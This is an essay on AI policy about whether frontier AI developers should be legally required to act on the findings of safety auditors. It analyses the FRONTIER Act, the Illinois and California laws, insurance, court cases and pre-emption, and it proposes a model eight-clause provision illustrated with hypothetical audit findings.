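Supporters of mandatory AI audits disagree about whether developers should have to act on the results. Some think that until better safety standards exist, auditors should check only whether a company keeps its promises, while others want the state to set a standard now. Critics would drop the audit mandate or rely on courts and insurers to put pressure on developers. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Congress has not passed, comes close to imposing a duty to act. It would make the largest developers respond to an auditor's recommendations within 14 days, but it has no clear penalty for refusing to carry them out.

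### Checking promises first

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for legislators, who may lock in rules that do not work if they act too early but may leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. On this view, the disclosures that California's SB 53 requires from companies will give later legislators more evidence. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) agrees that transparency is the right place to start, because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

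*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, defends the Illinois audit partly because it is modest. Auditors will check a developer against its own framework, which they can do even though experts still disagree about safety benchmarks. The center sees this as a first stage and wants other states to set substantive standards for frameworks. It also warns that some developers' commitments, such as a statement that the company "may also solicit external expert input", are too vague to audit.

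This is a good argument against writing a 99 percent pass mark for biological-misuse filters into a statute today, but it also supports making developers respond to findings. If audits are meant to produce evidence for later policy, the developer's reasons for keeping a weak filter are as useful as the auditor's reasons for criticising it. Illinois will collect only the auditor's reasons, with redactions.

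### No audit mandate until there are standards

NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) argues that there are no recognised standards for a frontier safety audit, no certified auditors and no agreed method, yet companies could face penalties of up to $3 million. NetChoice asked legislators to remove the audit requirement or first commission a study of whether the necessary auditors and standards exist. The head of Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose partners include Google, Apple and Amazon, called the Illinois system "all liability and no standards", according to the law firm Akerman.

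Others in the industry are less opposed to audits in principle. Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told a panel in December 2026 that legislators should first define what an audit measures, and suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

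The NYU Stern Center replies that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the mandate will encourage people to train as auditors and write standards. One draft of California's SB 53 also delayed its annual audit requirement so that the new industry could grow, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that without some form of third-party verification, officials may enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases.

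Nobody knows how soon there will be enough good auditors, and a bad audit could give the public false confidence. But the lack of standards matters much less for Finding A, the skipped test, than for Finding B, the weak filter.

NetChoice also criticizes a ban on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable catastrophic risk", asking whether a 0.1 percent chance would be reasonable, or 0.01 percent. The Illinois Act as signed has no such ban, so this criticism seems to concern an earlier draft. The question is still a fair one for anyone who proposes a substantive duty.

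### State standards and licensed verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, want the government to license private regulators. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, which Hadfield co-wrote, says these regulators would verify whether AI developers comply. In Hadfield's version, public officials set the outcome companies must achieve, and the private regulators compete to find good ways to achieve and check it. Elected officials would remain responsible for how much risk the public bears, while specialists could update the tests.

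Developers may choose the most lenient verifier, so the government has to monitor verifiers' results and revoke the licences of bad ones.

The FRONTIER Act would turn much of this into law. It would apply its strictest duties to developers that, over the previous three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire a federally licensed IVO, which would assess the company at least every six months. After an assessment:

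1. The IVO sends its report, including any corrective actions it recommends, to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do about those recommendations.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary of the findings and the IVO's opinion.

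The Under Secretary could order another assessment to check whether the developer had carried out the corrective actions. A developer that failed to respond could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. That is more than the $550,000 a day that delaying a new model cost the hypothetical developer in the Illinois example, so the penalty should at least get developers to respond.

A developer could apparently answer that it intends to do nothing. The IVO would then report that this was inadequate, but the bill does not list an unfavorable opinion or a declined recommendation as a violation. The bill does direct the Under Secretary to make rules about "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". That phrase is in a section on licensing IVOs, so it may refer to the IVO's failings rather than the developer's.

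The bill's safety standard is also flawed because it requires an IVO to judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that brings society $10 billion in benefits a year, with an expected $1 billion in catastrophic harm, would pass with a weak filter even if a stronger one would prevent $900 million of that harm for $50 million. Developers of more useful models could therefore justify weaker filters. A better test would be whether each further mitigation is worth its cost.

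### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues, in the January 2026 proposal led by the nonprofit AVERI, focus on the quality of auditors. They want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. They also propose standard contract terms to stop developers from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods before people can move between auditing and the industry.

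Such a body would certify auditors and approve standards for their work, which could address two of NetChoice's complaints. It could also notice if one auditor's clients never received an unfavourable finding. But it would supervise auditors, not developers, and the proposal's eight design principles and eight next steps include no duty to carry out an auditor's recommendations.

Brundage and colleagues rely on other incentives to increase the use of audits. They recommend making audits a condition of some government contracts, with stricter requirements in fields such as health and defence. They also want governments to settle whether insurers may exclude AI risks from ordinary policies, and to require frontier companies that sell to the state to have explicit cover for those risks.

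### Liability and insurance

An insurer could give a developer a financial reason to follow a recommendation without any official deciding whether the filter is good enough. Suppose an insurer would pay $500 million after a biological incident, and estimates the annual chance of one at 2 percent with the present filter and 0.4 percent with the stronger one. The stronger filter cuts its expected annual payout from $10 million to $2 million, so it can offer a discount of up to $8 million a year. If the filter costs the developer $5 million a year in lost business, accepting the auditor's advice could save it up to $3 million a year. The insurer also has a good reason to send someone to check that the filter works.

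The discount reflects only losses that the policy covers. If the incident would cause $50 billion of damage, the stronger filter reduces expected harm by $800 million a year, but the discount is still at most $8 million. A developer that would lose $20 million a year by using the stronger filter would therefore keep the weak one. Insurers also have little past data for estimating the 2 percent.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University and a co-author of the AVERI proposal, has suggested that when an AI system causes a smaller harm, courts should add punitive damages to reflect the catastrophe that the same conduct might have caused. This would make Finding B more expensive to ignore, but courts could award the damages only after somebody had been hurt. The US Supreme Court has also held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation are constitutional.

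Liability seems more useful as a supplement to a duty to act than as a replacement for it. For example, an insurer could read a developer's written refusals to act on audit findings before setting the developer's premium.

### Mistaken, timid and outdated findings

A duty to carry out every recommendation would in effect turn private auditors into regulators. Auditors can be wrong, and they can contradict one another, as OpenAI's reviewers did over a test for gpt-oss. Leaving the final decision to a public official avoids most of this problem. But the official may do too little, as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did, so the official also needs a deadline.

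Auditors may soften a finding that will cost a client money, as the false pollution readings in Gujarat suggest. Penalizing developers only for failing to fix findings on time would reduce this temptation, because a company that fixed every finding by the deadline would pay nothing.

The FRONTIER Act also gives the auditor an incentive to report problems. An IVO loses its licence if a model it verified falls short of the safety standard, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. However, this could encourage an IVO to recommend every safeguard it can think of, because doing so protects its licence and the developer bears the cost. Developers therefore need a way to refuse recommendations, and OSHA's four grounds for declining a safety recommendation are a good starting point.

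The objection that fixed standards quickly become outdated applies most strongly to numbers written into a statute. A legislature can instead set a general standard and let a regulator update the tests. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to review the minimum requirements for developers' frameworks at least once a year. An order about a single model is less likely to become outdated than a general rule, but the developer might avoid it by releasing a slightly different model. The bill's emergency orders would normally cover modified versions too.

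A duty to correct broken commitments could lead developers to make fewer commitments. Minimum requirements for frameworks would limit this effect. Legislators could also bar developers from weakening a commitment while an audit finding about it is unresolved.

### Vague standards and vague orders

In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order because it was too indefinite to enforce. The FTC had ordered LabMD, a medical testing laboratory, to set up a "reasonably designed" data security program after file-sharing software on an employee's computer exposed personal information about 9,300 people. The court objected that the order did not require LabMD to stop any specific practice and instead imposed an "indeterminable standard of reasonableness".

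The judges imagined the FTC later accusing LabMD of disobeying its order. The FTC's expert would testify that a reasonable program includes a particular safeguard, and LabMD's expert would disagree. If the order did not mention the safeguard, a judge could not fairly punish LabMD for leaving it out.

An order to "strengthen the biological-misuse filter" would invite the same argument, as would a law that made an auditor's vaguely worded recommendation binding. An order to reach a specific result in a specific test by a set date would be much less open to that argument.

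*LabMD* limits regulators' orders more than it limits statutes. The court assumed for the sake of argument that careless data security could be an unfair practice under the FTC's broad statute. Akerman notes that judges are less strict about vagueness in civil regulatory laws than in criminal ones. So legislators can probably impose a general duty to mitigate, if the regulator makes its orders specific. The decision binds only federal courts in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, but a developer elsewhere could cite it.

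### Compelled speech and private power

A developer might claim that making it answer an auditor violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. According to the law firm Akerman, courts are lenient when a law requires "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in a commercial setting. The firm thinks the Illinois disclosures would probably survive. It contrasts them with a California law, found problematic by a federal appeals court, that made social media companies reveal their opinions on contested subjects such as hate speech.

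A written answer to Finding B could contain both facts, such as "The filter stopped 90 of 100 requests", and opinions, such as "90 percent is enough". Legislators would reduce the risk by asking the developer for test results, planned measures and its own reasons, without making it admit that its model is unsafe. Sending the answer to the regulator instead of publishing it should also help, though it would not remove the objection entirely.

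The Constitution also restricts handing government power to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers and miners set wages and hours for others in the industry. Four years later, it upheld a system in which private boards proposed coal prices and a public commission decided whether to approve them. In 2025, it similarly allowed the Federal Communications Commission to use a private company's financial projections because the commission kept the final decision. These are federal cases, and some state courts are stricter, but a law that lets auditors recommend changes is much easier to defend in court than one that lets them order changes.

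### Federal pre-emption as of December 2026

No federal statute currently stops states from requiring AI audits. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the main federal moves against state AI laws over the past year have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed FTC statement. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funding. These measures may discourage state legislators, but they do not repeal any state law.

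Congress could stop states from imposing a duty to act on audit findings, although the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July 2026 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as targets. The bill would almost certainly bar a new state duty to act on audit findings.

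Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, has since changed her approach. Her outline of 19 November would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and that she may proceed without her Republican co-author. Her office has not released the full text. State legislators can therefore act, but Congress could still limit what they can do.

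### A model provision

A legislature could combine these ideas in eight clauses. The numbers are illustrative:

1. A developer must keep its published safety commitments. It must also adopt any feasible mitigation of a catastrophic risk unless the costs, including lost legitimate uses, clearly outweigh the reduction in risk.
2. The auditor lets the developer point out factual errors in a draft, then sends the full, unredacted report to the developer and the regulator on the same day.
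3. Within 30 days, the developer answers each recommendation in writing. It either gives a completion date or refuses and supplies evidence.
4. It may refuse because the finding is factually wrong, another measure would protect people at least as well, the recommended measure is infeasible, or the costs clearly outweigh the reduction in risk. If it has broken the law or its own framework, it must correct the breach, though it may propose a different way of doing so.
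5. The auditor comments within 14 days. If the two still disagree, the regulator has 60 days to accept the refusal or order a specific result by a specific date, with written reasons.
6. The developer may appeal against an order to an independent expert panel and then to a court. The order waits for the panel's decision unless the regulator shows that delay would be dangerous.
7. A finding stays open until an auditor has verified the fix. Until then, the developer may not weaken the related commitment, and any order also covers modified versions of the model and its successors.
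8. The regulator may fine a developer up to 0.01 percent of annual turnover a day for a late or false answer, a missed completion date or disobeying an order. There is no fine for receiving a finding or for refusing in good faith on a permitted ground.

Clause 1 resembles British workplace safety law, which requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". The clause gives the regulator a standard for Finding B without setting a number in the statute. Developers would fight this clause hardest, because they could not avoid it by writing a vaguer framework.

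The cost ground in clause 4 gives developers more room to refuse than OSHA's list does. Costs should count, since a misuse filter can block legitimate medical research, but a determined developer could interpret this ground very broadly. The regulator's power to reject the refusal limits this.

The provision has several stages of appeal because different kinds of mistakes are possible. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without influencing the auditor's conclusions. An expert panel is better suited to disputes about how well a filter works, and a court can decide whether the regulator stayed within its powers. The FRONTIER Act allows an expedited hearing on an emergency order and puts the burden of proof on the Secretary of Commerce, but the order normally stays in force during the review. Clause 6 reverses that default for ordinary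 disputes because a weak filter is not usually an emergency.

The maximum fine would be $2 million a day for the developer with $20 billion in turnover, more than three times what a day's delay to a new model costs it. For a company with $500 million in turnover, the maximum would be $50,000 a day.

### Findings A and B under the provision

An auditor reports both findings on 1 September 2028. The developer has no record of the filter test, so it cannot plausibly dispute Finding A. By 1 October it must give a date for running the test, and the finding stays open until the auditor has seen the results. Clause 7 would stop the developer from weakening its testing promise that autumn, which the developer did in the Illinois example, and another untested release in December would be a new violation.

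The developer refuses the recommendation in Finding B because the stronger filter would block too many legitimate questions, and it has to support this with figures. Suppose its users ask 2 million legitimate biology questions a month. The present filter wrongly blocks 2,000 of them, and the stronger one would block 6,000. Users also make 1,000 dangerous requests a month, of which 100 get through the present filter and 10 would get through the stronger one. The stronger filter would therefore stop another 90 dangerous requests a month but wrongly block another 4,000 legitimate questions, or about 44 for each additional dangerous request stopped.

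The auditor replies by 15 October that the developer could give verified researchers a separate version with fewer restrictions, which would avoid most of the mistaken blocks. The regulator has until 14 December to decide. It might accept the refusal if the developer showed that its other safeguards caught nearly all of the 100 requests, or that the answers gave no real help to someone making a weapon. The provision means the developer could no longer settle the matter alone, though it does not guarantee a stronger filter.

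If the regulator rejects the refusal, it has to word the order carefully. A filter that stops 99 percent of dangerous requests on average would still, by chance, let two or more through in about a quarter of 100-request tests. The regulator could instead require a test of 1,000 dangerous requests and allow no more than 17 to get through. If each result were independent, the chance of a 99 percent filter failing would be less than 2 percent, as would the chance of a 97 percent filter passing. An order in that form, with a deadline of 1 March 2029, would also answer the objection in *LabMD*.

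An appeal could take months, and the developer might replace the model in the meantime. The order would carry over to the new model, so the developer would gain less by waiting than it does under most existing laws.

### Which parts need legislation

No regulator in Illinois, California or New York could adopt the whole provision under its present powers. Some parts need less new authority than others:

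| Part of the provision | Could a regulator do it without new legislation? |
|---|---|
| A written answer to each recommendation | Probably in New York, by a rule covering reports that developers already receive. The European Commission can demand answers case by case. Illinois could only ask for them with any confidence |
| Unredacted reports | Perhaps in New York, as an additional reporting requirement. The Commission can already demand documents. Illinois would have to amend its Act |
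| Limited grounds for refusal and a ban on weakening commitments | No. Both restrict what a developer may decide, and no present state law clearly authorises that |
| Verification of the fix | Only in part. A state regulator could ask what happened, but would need legislation to make the developer pay for a follow-up audit |
| A duty to mitigate and orders for specific mitigations | Not in the three states. The EU AI Act already has a general duty and lets the Commission request mitigations after its own evaluation |
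| Daily fines for missed fixes and disobeyed orders | Not in the three states. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses its request, but not one that only misses an auditor's deadline |

A state could enact the provision in two stages. Clauses 2 and 3 and the duty to correct broken promises need no agreed measure of AI safety, so they could take effect with the first Illinois audits in 2028. The power to order a stronger filter could take effect later, once the state had hired people able to judge the evidence and had reviewed a year or two of developers' refusals.
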